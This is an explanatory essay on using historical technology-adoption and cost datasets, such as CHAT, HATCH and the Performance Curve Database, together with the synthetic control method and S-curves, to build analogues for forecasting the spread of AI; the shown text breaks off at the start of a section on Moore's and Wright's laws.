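# Historical technology datasets as sources of analogues for forecasting AI

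## What must a dataset contain before it can supply analogues for AI?

Historical technology datasets record how past technologies spread, became cheaper or performed better. Economic historians, energy researchers and innovation scholars built most of them to explain past change, but forecasters can use them too. A new technology has little history of its own, so a forecaster can look for older technologies with similar early years and assume that the new one will follow a comparable path. Artificial intelligence (AI) is an obvious candidate for this approach. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) name AI and renewable energy among the transitions for which they consider forecasts vital.

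The weak point of forecasting AI from past technologies is the choice of analogue. AI resembles electricity in the number of industries it could reach, and the smartphone in how quickly people can start using it. A forecaster who picks electricity expects factories and offices to take decades to reorganise, while one who picks the smartphone expects most adults to be users within about ten years. Neither history shows which one applies to AI. Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, report that forecasting from a single similar product, which some researchers call "guessing by analogy", suffers from unclear criteria for choosing the analogue and from missing data on products that failed. Combining several past technologies under a stated rule partly fixes the first problem, because other people can repeat the calculation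 and dispute its inputs. It also makes the forecast less dependent on the accidents of one history, such as a war or a patent dispute, but it does not supply the missing data on failed products.

### The synthetic control method

Economists already have a procedure for building such a combination, called the synthetic control method. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced it in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country, and researchers have since used it mostly to estimate the effects of policies. For example, California adopted a large tobacco control programme in 1988. Nobody can observe what would have happened there without the programme, but a weighted average of other states can serve as a substitute. The gap between California and that average is the estimated effect of the programme.

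Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, a review in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, sets out the steps. The analyst starts with a target, the unit whose path is in question, and with its record over some early periods. Next comes a donor pool: other units with a record of the same outcome over the early periods and over later ones. Each donor receives a weight. No weight may be negative, and the weights must sum to one. Within those limits the analyst chooses the weights that bring the donors' average early record, and their average on other characteristics that help to predict the outcome, as close as possible to the target's. The same weights, applied to the donors' later records, give the later path of the composite:

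composite(t) = w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + … + w_JY_J(t)

Here Y_j(t) is the outcome of donor j at time t, w_j is its weight and J is the number of donors.

Abadie's running example is West Germany before the reunification of 1990. Sixteen other industrialised countries formed the donor pool, and only five received any weight: Austria 0.42, the United States 0.22, Japan 0.16, Switzerland 0.11 and the Netherlands 0.09. West German output per head averaged 15,809 dollars a year over 1981–90, compared with 15,802 for the weighted composite of these five and 14,817 for Austria, the most similar single country.

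Synthetic control was built to evaluate policies, but it can also be used to forecast a new technology, with the composite's later path as the forecast. *Differentially Private Synthetic Control* (2023) gives the general justification that the weighted donors predict the target's future if nothing sets the target apart from them after the early periods. In *Outside the Box*, Klößner and Pfeifer (2016) used the method to forecast US output growth one quarter ahead, with time-shifted copies of the same series as donors. Their forecasts beat standard methods in about half of the comparisons. That is a respectable result, but they had quarterly data going back to 1947, whereas AI forecasters have a short record and want to forecast years ahead.

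Matching records by age rather than calendar year creates another difficulty. West Germany and its donors lived through the same years and the same oil shocks, and the method relies on the movements they shared. A technology forecast compares the tenth year of the railway with the tenth year of something invented a century and a half later, and no common shock links the two. The match is informative about the future only if technologies tend to go through the same process at the same age, and the calculation can't be used to test that assumption.

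### A worked example with two donors

Suppose that a target has two observations, 2 and then 4, and that the donor pool holds two older technologies with three observations each.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 | 4 | unknown |
| Donor A | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Donor B | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Composite, half A and half B | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Equal weights reproduce the target's early record exactly, and no other weights do. Applied to period 3, they project 10.

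Now suppose donor B was recorded in hundreds, so that its early values are 0.03 and 0.05. In period 1 the largest permitted average is 1, with all the weight on donor A, but the target is 2, so no permitted weights match. A computer program will still return an answer, with full weight on A, an error of one unit in each early period, and a projection of 9. Weights of 0.5 on A and 50 on B would restore both the match and the projection of 10, but they do not sum to one, so the change of units alone removes donor B from the forecast.

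### Requirements for the dataset

The example shows why a dataset needs a common outcome, in units that mean the same thing for every technology. Abadie notes that weights that sum to one make sense only for variables that do not scale with the size of the unit, such as prices, or that the analyst has already corrected for size, such as output per head. Where levels cannot be matched, he suggests growth rates as one option. In the example, the target grows by 100 percent between its two observations, donor A by 200 percent and donor B by 67 percent, whether B is counted in units or in hundreds. A quarter of the weight on A and three quarters on B now match the target, and the projection for period 3 becomes 9.6. Switching to growth rates makes donor B usable, but it also changes the weights and the projection. Abadie warns that it can magnify noise in the data too.

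The records also need a common starting point. If the compiler of donor B missed its first period, B's record begins 5, 11. The weights that fit the target in period 1 are then three quarters on A and one quarter on B, and they give 5 in period 2, when the target is 4. For real technologies, the starting point could be the invention, the first sale or the year in which one percent of households owned the technology. AI's starting point is hard to choose because it could be the beginning of the research field in the 1950s or the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

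Two early observations are far too few. If we add a donor C with the record 2, 4, 30, it matches the target's early record by itself. The half-and-half mixture of A and B also matches, as does any blend of the two solutions, so every projection from 10 to 30 has a perfect early fit. A third observation of the target would separate the candidates. According to Abadie, when shared influences drive the outcomes and the early fit is good, the possible bias shrinks as the number of early periods grows and rises with the number of donors. A large donor pool with a short early record is therefore a bad combination, and a forecaster of AI is likely to have it. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) lists as an error the belief that a closer early match shows which version of the method is right.

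Extra early observations also allow a test. Abadie treats German reunification as if it had happened in 1980, fits the weights on the years before it, and finds that the composite follows West Germany closely through the 1980s. Somebody forecasting AI could likewise hold out the last few years of its record as a test, provided that enough earlier years remain to fit on. But a longer record can mislead if some other process drove the early figures.

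Each donor's record must run past the stage the target has reached. If donor B's record had stopped after period 2, half of the composite's value in period 3 would be missing. The forecast can extend only as far as the shortest record among the donors with nonzero weight.

With descriptive attributes, a forecaster can reject donor C for reasons other than its fit. A dataset might record a technology's launch price, the infrastructure it needs, or whether households or firms buy it. Abadie recommends such predictors especially when there are few early periods, because they lower the risk of a match by luck. There is some evidence that attributes help predict adoption. Vartanova and colleagues had 678 American adults rate 65 consumer technologies on qualities such as usefulness and ease of use, then predicted the ownership of each technology from the other 64. The average error was 12.0 percentage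 points, compared with 14.4 for a prediction from the technology's age alone. From 2022 to 2025, though, predictions from the same ratings were no better than assuming that ownership would not change.

Compilers should also admit donors regardless of how they turned out. Imagine a technology D that began exactly like A and then stalled: 1, 3, 3. Half D and half B fit the target perfectly and project 7. With D in the pool, every projection from 7 to 10 is equally well supported. If the compiler left D out because nobody remembers it, survivorship bias would make 10 look like the only supported projection. Analysts studying policies can guard against this bias by fixing the donors and weights, and even publishing them, before the later outcomes exist. A historian of technology already knows the outcomes and has only a written rule of inclusion to rely on. Abadie allows analysts to drop a donor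 that suffered a large shock of its own, if the shock would not have affected the target. That exception is dangerous for technologies, because a ban or public scare that looks peculiar to one donor may be the kind of event that also happens to others, including AI.

Finally, the donors should not affect one another or the target. Abadie is concerned with spillovers from the event under study. If reunification drew investment away from Austria, the Austrian record understates growth without reunification, and the error carries into the composite. Spillovers between technologies are common. The personal computer and the internet each increased demand for the other, so a pool that includes both counts one boom twice. A series on chip prices or data-centre capacity that runs into the 2020s already reflects demand from AI.

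### The range restriction

If no weight is negative and the weights sum to one, a composite is a weighted average of its donors' values, so it cannot be higher than the largest or lower than the smallest. In the example, every permitted set of weights on A and B gives a projection between 9 and 11.

Economists imposed the rule to prevent extrapolation. Ordinary regression has no such restriction. In the German case, it reaches a perfect fit by giving negative weights to Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, so it relies on relationships holding beyond the range of the data. With the restricted method, a poor match is visible. West German inflation averaged 2.6 percent, which was too low for the donors to reproduce, and the composite's averaged 3.5 percent. Abadie advises against using the method when the overall fit is poor.

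For AI, this restriction is the method's most important property. If AI spreads or improves faster than every technology in the pool, no choice of weights will produce a composite that matches it. A composite built from growth rates can reach a higher level than any technology in the pool, but its growth in each period still cannot exceed that of the fastest one. The method therefore assumes that AI falls within the range of precedent, and the width of that range depends on the dataset.

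### S-curves and saturation levels

The records of successful technologies often follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. The simplest version is the logistic curve, which Pierre-François Verhulst devised in 1838 to describe the growth of populations:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the saturation level, the ceiling on growth. The constant k sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the midpoint, when the curve reaches half of L and grows fastest. The curve is nearly exponential when it is well below L.

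Because of that near-exponential start, a young technology's own data are a poor guide to where it will level off. Suppose two curves both have k = 0.5, but one has a ceiling of 100 and its midpoint in year 10, while the other has a ceiling of 1,000 and its midpoint in year 14.6. Both stand at 0.67 in year 0. In year 4 they stand at 4.7 and 5.0, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. By year 20 they have reached 99 and 937. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) found in simulations that standard fitting techniques place the ceiling too low, and that this bias can persist even when 30 percent of the curve is visible. Only donors that have completed their S-curves can supply the missing information about levelling off.

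S-curves also cause problems for weighted averages. Kellogg, Mogstad and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Matching and Synthetic Control to Trade Off Biases from Extrapolation*, show that averaging unlike donors misleads when the outcome does not change in proportion to the characteristics used to match them. Suppose two donors and a target all have a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint in year 10, but the donors have k = 0.2 and k = 0.6 and the target has k = 0.4. Weighting the donors equally matches the target's k exactly, yet in year 5 their average is 15.8 and the target is at 11.9. Using only the most similar donor avoids this error but means relying on a single analogue again. Kellogg and colleagues therefore blend the two approaches, weighting each by how well it predicted earlier parts of the record.

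AI may not have a single ceiling. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that electricity and computing came in waves, each of which raised the ceiling, so a single logistic curve puts the ceiling too low. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, treats S-curves as regularities in past data, not as causal mechanisms or universal laws. On that view, a donor technology's completed curve shows where that technology levelled off but gives no reason why another must.

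Forecasters could draw on three kinds of dataset. Adoption histories, such as CHAT and HATCH, record how many people or firms use a technology, or how much of it is in use. Databases of performance curves, such as the Performance Curve Database, hold yearly figures for a technology's unit cost or technical performance. Lafond's *Forecasting technological progress* (2025) reviews a decade of work on statistical models for such curves. Compilations of discontinuities, such as the one by the research group AI Impacts, collect cases in which a measure jumped several years ahead of its earlier trend. These cases matter for any composite analogue, because averaging dilutes a jump in one technology's record.

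## What do the histories of technology adoption record?

Economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn built the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset because they wanted to know why some countries are so much richer than others. Measured labour and capital account for only part of the gap. Economists call the rest total factor productivity and usually attribute it to technology, but checking that idea requires data on which technologies each country used, how much and when. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) describes how they assembled such data, aiming to cover as many technologies, countries and years as possible.

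### The contents of CHAT

CHAT covers 104 technologies in 161 countries, with one value for each technology, country and year. Some series, such as those on steamships, start in the early nineteenth century, though figures from that period often skip years. The data end in 2003. Most of the numbers come from existing compilations, including Brian Mitchell's *International Historical Statistics*, the World Bank's development indicators and the health statistics of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

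Health care supplies 44 of the technologies and transport 19. Agriculture, telecommunications and textiles have 8 each, steel has 7, finance 5 and tourism 2. Electricity production, computers and internet users belong to none of these eight sectors because they are general-purpose technologies, which many industries use. A forecaster of AI is most likely to want these three series, but the ones for computers and internet users end in 2003, when most countries were still at an early stage of adoption.

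Comin and Hobijn defined technology as broadly as they could and left the selection to users, so CHAT includes hotel beds and letters posted as well as tractors and cash machines. The count of 104 also overstates the number of separate histories. Ships fill ten columns, because CHAT gives the number and tonnage of sailing ships, steamships, motor ships, steam and motor ships together, and all ships. Railways fill five. A forecaster who put every column into the donor pool would count shipping ten times. All but three of the health series come from the OECD, so they cover few poor countries. Many of them count operations such as hip replacements, and the number of operations depends on the age of the population as well as on the technique.

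Some series measure the capital goods in use, such as the tonnage of sailing ships. Others measure what people made with the technology, such as tonnes of steel from oxygen furnaces. The rest count users, such as households that subscribe to cable television. These measures can move differently even for one technology. In a recession, for example, steelmakers might halve their output but keep all their furnaces.

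The aviation series in CHAT count the traffic of airlines registered in a country, wherever they fly, so a small country with a large airline appears to have a lot of air travel. Car numbers come mainly from registration records and may include vehicles that no longer run. The list of variables also contains mistakes, such as giving the definition of cardiac catheterisation for cataract surgery. Anyone who gives a CHAT series a large weight in a forecast should check the original source.

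### Extensive and intensive measures

An extensive measure gives the share of potential adopters who use a technology at all. The classic example is Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of the fraction of American farmers who had adopted hybrid corn. An intensive measure gives the amount of a technology in use, or of output made with it, usually divided by population or GDP. It rises when more people adopt the technology or when existing users increase their use. CHAT contains both kinds, but most of its series are intensive.

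Payment cards show the difference. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, a handbook chapter, split the number of card transactions per person into two factors:

transactions per person = share of people with a card × transactions per cardholder

The share of people with a card is the extensive measure, and the number of card transactions per person is the intensive one. Thirty transactions per person a year could mean that everybody has a card and uses it 30 times, or that a tenth of the population has one and uses it 300 times.

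Comin and Hobijn prefer intensive measures partly for practical reasons. An extensive measure requires surveys of individual firms or households, and fifty years after Griliches such surveys covered only a few countries and a limited number of years. It also requires deciding who counts as a potential adopter, and the answer can change as the technology improves. Only large organisations were plausible buyers of early computers, but later almost every household was. An extensive measure also misses depth of use, since a company counts as an adopter whether one employee uses the technology or all of them do. Gregory Clark's work on cotton mills suggests that this omission can be serious. Around 1910, the number of machines each worker operated accounted for most of the difference in productivity between countries.

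CHAT became so large because national statistics on production and equipment are enough to build an intensive measure for many countries. But intensive measures are harder to interpret, as Comin and Hobijn admit, because they mix the number of users with the amount each one uses. Each measure also has its own units, though taking logarithms or converting it into years behind the United States can make this less of an obstacle.

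For forecasting, the more serious problem with measures that include use per adopter is that they have no fixed ceiling. An extensive measure cannot exceed 100 percent, and there are good explanations for why it should follow an S-curve. People may learn about a technology from those who already use it, so adoption is slow when there are few users and slows again when nearly everyone has heard of it. Or adoption may be worthwhile first for those with the lowest costs or the largest gains, and only later for everyone else. Both explanations concern the number of adopters and give no reason to expect use per adopter to level off.

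An early version of CHAT supports this. Comin, Hobijn and Emilie Rovito fitted a logistic curve to 5,678 series, each for one technology in one country. They could not fit the curve to 1,291 series because the data covered only the late stages of diffusion, and in another 466 the technology was in decline because a better one had appeared. Comin and Mestieri report that the logistic curve failed to describe 53 percent of the remaining 3,921. The largest group of failures, 1,098 series, was for technologies whose ceiling kept rising, including cars, lorries, televisions and personal computers. Another 454 had a negative growth rate although nothing had superseded the technology. In Tanzania, for example, cars per person fell because the population grew faster than the number of cars.

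This limits what CHAT can contribute, because many of its intensive series show no levelling off for a forecaster to copy.

### Borders, definitions and decline

Borders moved repeatedly over two centuries. When one part made up most of a state that split or merged, Comin and Hobijn treated that part and the whole as a single country. Russia and the Soviet Union share a record, as do West Germany and Germany. Where the parts were closer to equal, as in Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia and Korea, the whole and the parts appear as separate countries. Either choice can distort a donor, because a joint record may jump when the territory grows and separate records are shorter. Dividing by population removes only part of the jump if people in the new territory used the technology less.

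Definitions also changed. Danish shipping statistics left out ferries and fishing vessels until 1831 and included them afterwards. Both counts exist for 1831, and Comin and Hobijn used the overlap to estimate the earlier figures under the newer definition. They did the same elsewhere, always adjusting older figures to fit the most recent definition. This method preserves growth rates within each period but assumes that the excluded items grew as fast as the rest.

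CHAT also records the decline of technologies such as sailing ships, Bessemer steel and cheques, whose series fall as other technologies replace them. Researchers who want to study only the spread of a technology can cut its series when the technology becomes obsolete, and Comin and Hobijn discuss how to choose the year. Researchers could use the year the successor was invented, but poor countries often adopt old technologies long after rich countries have replaced them. They could wait until the distribution of the technology across countries stops changing, but that is hard to establish in a sample of rich and poor countries. Or they could cut each country's series at its peak.

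Uncut series are better for forecasting, although cutting each one at its peak is convenient. The use of a particular AI product could well decline, and no composite can project a fall if every donor's record ends at its highest point. Cutting at the peak also treats the last year of a growing series as its peak, so a country where computer use was still rising in 2003 would seem to have finished adopting computers.

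### The predecessor and the later copies

CHAT grew out of a smaller collection, the Historical Cross-Country Technology Adoption Dataset (HCCTAD), which accompanied an article that Comin and Hobijn published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2004. According to Our World in Data's *Historical Cross Country Technology Adoption Dataset (Comin & Hobijn, 2004)*, it covers major technologies of the past 250 years in the leading industrialised economies. It is narrower than CHAT and includes no poor countries. Comin and Hobijn's *HCCTA Data* provides it free as a spreadsheet and a text file on the website of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The web address printed in the CHAT note now leads to the HCCTAD page, so it is easy to download the wrong dataset.

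Some copies of CHAT are listed with later dates. On the data-sharing site DataHub, the page *Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT)* gives the period of the same file as 1800–2008 in one place and 1750–2008 in another. DataHub cites the 2009 note as its source, but in that note Comin and Hobijn put the last year at 2003. Individual series may run slightly later. Kenny and Yang (2022), in the Center for Global Development working paper *Technology and Development*, found CHAT figures for railway lines up to 2004. A forecaster should check the last filled-in year of each series and treat 2003 as the general limit.

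Kenny and Yang extended many of the series to about 2020, but had difficulty joining old and new statistics. For a dozen variables, including computers, internet users and mobile subscriptions, they replaced CHAT's figures with newer sources that had longer or fuller series. For cars and electricity production, they averaged the two sources over the years in which both had data, with weights that changed gradually from year to year. They could not join some series at all. CHAT counts magnetic resonance scanners, whereas the newer source counts scans. For steel, the old and new figures overlapped in only 14 observations and differed by about 47 percent. Simply attaching recent data to the end of CHAT might produce sudden jumps that never happened, and a composite built from those series would carry the jumps into a forecast for AI.

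### Adoption lags and intensity of use

In a 2010 article, Comin and Hobijn used CHAT to estimate adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in each country. They found that lags had shrunk. As Comin and Mestieri summarise the result in their handbook chapter, a technology invented ten years later than another had, on average, a lag about four years shorter.

The arrival date is often missing from the data, so the method infers it from the shape of the later record. The handbook chapter starts from a simplified version of the curve:

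ln(use) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The constants b and c are specific to the technology and the same in every country, while a and D differ between countries. A larger D moves the whole curve to the right, and a smaller a moves it down. D can be estimated because the last term is a logarithm, which rises steeply at first and then quickly flattens. With c equal to 1, this term raises use by 20 percent a year five years after the technology reaches a country, but by only 2 percent a year after fifty years. A country whose curve is still bending sharply must therefore have adopted the technology recently. The full version also allows for each country's income and wages.

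Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated both the lag and the height of the curve, and called the height the intensity of use. They chose the 25 technologies with the broadest coverage of rich and poor countries and with data on the early years. Of the resulting 1,841 pairs of technology and country, 65 percent produced an estimate that was both precise and plausible. The average lag was 42 years. In the average country, the intensity of use was 47 percent of the average for 17 countries that the historian Angus Maddison classed as Western, a group that includes Japan. The following table shows their results for some technologies that an AI forecaster might consider as donors, with the intensities converted from logarithms into percentages.

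| Technology | Invention | Average lag (years) | Standard deviation of lag (years) | Intensity relative to Western average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 65 | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 33 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 21 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 24 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 2 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 5 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 3 | 47% |

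Comin and Mestieri then compared Western countries with the rest of the world and found that the gap in adoption lags had narrowed while the gap in intensity of use had widened. For a technology from 1820, their regression implies a typical lag of about 37 years in Western countries and 79 years elsewhere. For one from 1983, the figures are about 11 and 14 years. Intensity of use outside the West was about 55 percent of the Western level for a technology from 1820 and 24 percent for one from 1983. They calculate that the two trends together account for three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000.

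There are reasons to be careful with both trends. The data end in 2003, so the longest observable lag is 20 years for a technology invented in 1983, but up to two centuries for the spinning spindle of 1779. A country that took 30 years to get the internet would be missing from the sample. This cut-off may explain some of the fall in lags and some of the convergence. It also affects intensity, the long-run height of the curve, which Comin and Mestieri had to estimate from the first years of growth for mobile phones and the internet. They also assume that their 25 technologies are representative of everything invented in the period, but all 25 were successes, so the sample has survivorship bias.

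Comin and Mestieri tested their main modelling assumption by letting the bend of the curve differ between countries, and could not reject a common bend in 94 percent of cases. They also considered whether intensity outside the West dropped once, around 1860, and then stayed constant, but a steady decline fitted the data better.

Kenny and Yang used later data and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They mostly measured use per person, whereas Comin and Mestieri measured it relative to income. In 2020 the poorest fifth of countries had 64 percent as many mobile subscriptions per person as the richest fifth, up from none in 1980. For cars, the ratio rose from 3 percent in 1930 to 33 percent in 2020, though in a sample of only 25 countries. Production technologies converged less. The poorest countries' electricity consumption per person was 2.7 percent of the richest countries' in 1970 and 2.5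 percent in 2010. This contrast suggests that the gap in intensity of use is real for technologies that require heavy investment by firms and utilities, and that an estimate from 2003 was too early to settle the question for mobile phones. AI could follow either pattern, because people can use a chatbot on a phone they already own, but an industry that wants to reorganise its work around AI needs capital and skilled staff.

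### Choosing a country as donor

Each record in CHAT covers one technology in one country, so a forecaster has to choose a country as well as a technology. The natural starting point is the country being forecast. For AI use in American firms, American records already reflect the income, wages and institutions that will affect the outcome. Using those records for Kenya would overstate the likely intensity of use, but a Kenyan record of the telephone would probably overstate the delay in adoption, because lags have shortened so much since the nineteenth century. For a poor country, the better analogues are recent technologies in countries with similar incomes, even though their records are short.

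Of the 161 countries, only nine have data on all 25 of Comin and Mestieri's technologies. Comin and Mestieri took the shape of each curve from the United States, the United Kingdom and France, which have the longest series, substituting Germany when one of the three lacked data for the early years. A forecaster who wants long records will end up with much the same countries.

Adding records of the same technology in more countries doesn't help much either. If the adoption curve bends the same way in nearly all countries, the telephone's histories in France and Italy differ only in when they start, and a hundred such records are not a hundred independent precedents. Adoption in one country also affects adoption in others through trade and falling prices, which violates the requirement that donors not affect one another.

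World totals rise more slowly than national ones because they mix countries at different stages of adoption. Suppose that two equally large countries follow the same logistic curve with k = 0.5, but the technology reaches one of them 15 years after the other. Each country takes about 9 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, while their combined total takes more than 20 years. A composite of national records would therefore overstate how fast worldwide use of AI will rise, unless AI arrives everywhere at once. If recent lags are as short as Comin and Mestieri estimate, this error is smaller for the internet than for the telephone.

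### HATCH

The Historical Adoption of Technologies dataset (HATCH) comes from climate research. Methods of removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere are mostly at an early stage, so their own records reveal little about their growth. Nemet, Greene and colleagues (2023) therefore collected the histories of agricultural, industrial and consumer technologies to serve as analogues, in *Dataset on the adoption of historical technologies informs the scale-up*. Unlike CHAT, HATCH was meant for forecasting from the start. It contained 148 technologies in 11 categories at publication, and a project web page, *Technology Adoption* (Greene, Nemet and colleagues, 2023), soon gave the number as over 200, including mobile phones and railways.

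The core of HATCH is a set of harmonised annual global series, though they do not all share one unit. *Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) Dataset* (2023), the entry in the online repository Zenodo, includes one file listing each technology's metric and category and another listing the sources. The 2023 paper used version 1.0, which had few national figures. Version 1.5 added many national series and more global ones, so a forecaster can use global analogues for a global target and national analogues for a national one.

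The newest version is larger again. *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) has 5,990 national series with at least ten observations each, covering 130 technologies and 228 countries. The United States has data on 120 of the technologies, the median country has data on 23, and 42 technologies have data from only one country. A forecaster who wants as many technologies as possible from a single country would therefore have to use American records.

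Greene and colleagues also added ten characteristics for each technology. These include its general category, the year it first went on sale, the size and cost of a unit, its lifetime, how much material it takes, how complex it is, and how far suppliers must adapt it to each customer. They also cover whether individuals or firms adopt it, whether it replaces something older, and whether it needs a feedstock such as fuel. These characteristics help to rule out donors that fit only by luck, and they are the main thing HATCH has that CHAT lacks.

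Greene and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each series to find out which characteristics affect the speed of adoption. A quality filter left 1,750 series from 112 technologies. At the median speed, a technology took 27.5 years to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. Small, cheap, standardised and short-lived technologies spread faster than large and complex ones. The technology's characteristics explained more of the variation in speed than the country's did, which suggests that a forecaster should put more effort into choosing the technology than the country. But no combination of the two explained more than 32 percent of the variation, so technologies with the same characteristics can still spread at very different speeds.

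Technologies that individuals adopt spread faster than those that firms adopt, seemingly because consumer products are small and cheap. When Greene and colleagues compared technologies of similar unit size, those adopted by individuals spread more slowly. Consumer access alone may therefore not make AI spread quickly.

The dataset shows adoption speeding up over time, but it is likely to leave out slow recent technologies. The estimated time from 10 to 90 percent falls from 44 years for the oldest technology, first sold in 1743, to 7.2 years for the newest, first sold in 2011. A slow technology from 1850 has had plenty of time to complete its curve, but a slow one from 2011 has had little more than a decade, so its record is still too short for a reliable fit. The fastest recent cases are therefore a biased guide to how quickly AI will spread.

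*Comprehensive national-level technology adoption dataset (1720-2022)* (Tankwa and Vazquez Bassat, 2025) is a newer compilation than HATCH. It covers 292 territories and includes details about each series. That is far more than the number of sovereign states, so the list must include dependencies, former states or regional groupings. Anyone adding up the territories should first check that they do not overlap.

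### American household series

Many popular charts of technology adoption show steepening curves for American households, from the telephone to the smartphone. Horace Dediu, a technology analyst who writes on the website Asymco, assembled a collection of this kind. The statistics site Our World in Data traced his sources, rebuilt the collection from them, and credits him in *Technology Diffusion*. The July 2019 version draws on about fifteen sources, including economic histories of household appliances, the US Census Bureau, the Pew Research Center, and the television ratings company Nielsen.

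These series are appealing because most are extensive measures, expressed as percentages with a natural ceiling of 100. They therefore meet the requirement for a common unit much better than tonnes of steel or numbers of tractors do. Many run close to saturation, unlike most intensive series. They also support one general finding. Michael Cox and Richard Alm showed in 1996 that new technologies reached a quarter of their potential adopters in the United States faster as the twentieth century went on. According to Comin and Mestieri, most studies of this type covered a single technology in one or a few countries, and Cox and Alm's was an exception.

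But two percentages are comparable only if they are shares of the same thing. If 80 of 100 households own a television, ownership is 80 percent. If those 100 households contain 250 people, and one person in each of the 80 households owns a mobile phone, phone ownership is 80 percent by household and 32 percent by person. The growth paths also differ, because a household counts as an adopter from its first phone onwards, while the count by person keeps rising as other members of the family buy theirs. In a composite that mixed the two measures, a difference in counting would appear as a difference in adoption speed.

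The Our World in Data collection mixes series that count different kinds of adopters. Its sources include surveys of people, censuses of households, and research on container shipping and on technology in central banks, where the potential adopters can't be households. Some curves also join different sources. The figures for refrigerators, dishwashers and four other appliances come from the Census Bureau for 1992 to 2011 and from an academic article for earlier years. These differences become harder to see when the data are copied again. DataHub's extract covers seven of the technologies, from the telephone to the smartphone, and puts all the values in a single column called adoption percentage.

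Forecasters of AI should first decide what their target measures, then use only historical series that measure the same thing. If the target is the share of American adults who use a chatbot, a household series for radio or television is not directly comparable, because one set serves the whole family. If the target is the share of firms that use AI, hardly any of these series are suitable. The collection is also American, and because it consists largely of products that became common, it can't be used to estimate how often promising products fail.

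### Coverage and access

| Dataset | Coverage | Type of unit | Last year | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAT | 104 technologies, 161 countries, from about 1800 | Mostly intensive: equipment, output or users, plus some shares | 2003 according to Comin and Hobijn; some copies claim 2008 | Free; DataHub hosts a copy, and NBER's printed address leads to HCCTAD |
| HCCTAD | Major technologies of the past 250 years in leading industrialised economies | Own unit for each technology | Not stated on NBER's download page | Free from NBER |
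| Kenny and Yang's extension of CHAT | CHAT's variables and some new ones; fewer in the authors' own analysis | Mostly amounts per person or per hectare, plus vaccination rates | About 2020, varying by series | Free, with joined and unjoined versions |
| HATCH | 148 technologies at publication; 130 technologies and 228 countries in the national series of 2026 | Own metric for each technology; global and national series | Varies by series | Free on Zenodo |
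| Tankwa and Vazquez Bassat's dataset | 292 territories, from 1720 | Adoption levels | 2022 | Mendeley Data |
| US household series | United States only, mainly consumer products | Mostly extensive: shares with differing denominators | Varies by series; updated July 2019 | Free from Our World in Data |

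## What do the databases of falling costs record?

Adoption histories such as CHAT show how widely people used a technology, but not how its cost changed from year to year. The Performance Curve Database provides some of this cost data. Béla Nagy and his collaborators built it at the Santa Fe Institute to find out whether any simple rule can predict a technology's cost.

### The 62 technologies and the 66 series

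*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses cost histories for 62 technologies, each covering 10 to 39 years. Nagy and colleagues included every history they could find in which the unit kept the same function throughout and both production and a price or cost were recorded for at least ten years without a gap. The figures came from research articles, government reports and market research, so coverage depends on what was published. Many of the chemical series end at the same time because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

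*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses 66 series and takes most of its data from the same database, but it does not include all of the earlier 62. Where the database had two series for one technology, Farmer and Lafond kept one. They also added outside data, such as the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome. Five of their series have fewer than ten years of data, too few for the 2013 rules, while the one for American milk has 79. Offshore gas pipelines, which Nagy and colleagues discussed, do not appear.

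Chemicals and metals make up 43 of the 66 series. Energy has ten, computer hardware, consumer durables and food have four each, and DNA sequencing has one. The median series has 16 years of data. Some near-duplicates remain, with two entries each for low-density polyethylene, aluminium and magnesium. One magnesium series covers 40 years and falls by about 4 percent a year, while the other covers 19 years and has no significant trend. A donor pool made from the whole list would mostly be a history of the post-war chemical industry, with parts of it counted twice.

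Both papers refer readers to a Santa Fe Institute website for the data, but it is unclear whether that site still works. The practical source is Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023), which republishes Farmer and Lafond's series for 1929 to 2013. It gives the unit as "various units", chosen to suit a chart, so readers can compare yearly percentage changes across technologies but not cost levels. The copy includes costs but not production, and it omits the last decade of progress in solar panels and chips.

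These databases often record prices in place of costs, because manufacturers usually keep their costs confidential while their prices are public. Farmer and Lafond describe most of their series as costs and only a few as prices, but the series for their main example, photovoltaic (solar) modules, consists of prices from market research firms. A price includes a profit margin, so it can rise in a shortage or fall in a price war while the technology stays the same.

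Price series can also miss changes in a product's quality. A kilowatt-hour of electricity was the same in 1950 and 2010, apart from the cost of making it cleaner and safer, but a series that tracks the price of a television misses the improvement in the picture. Farmer and Lafond wanted to correct for quality but found that it would take too much work, and dropping every doubtful series would have left them with little data.

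### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law is best known as the prediction by Gordon Moore, a former head of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalised version applies to the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of any technology:

cost = B·e^(−m·t)

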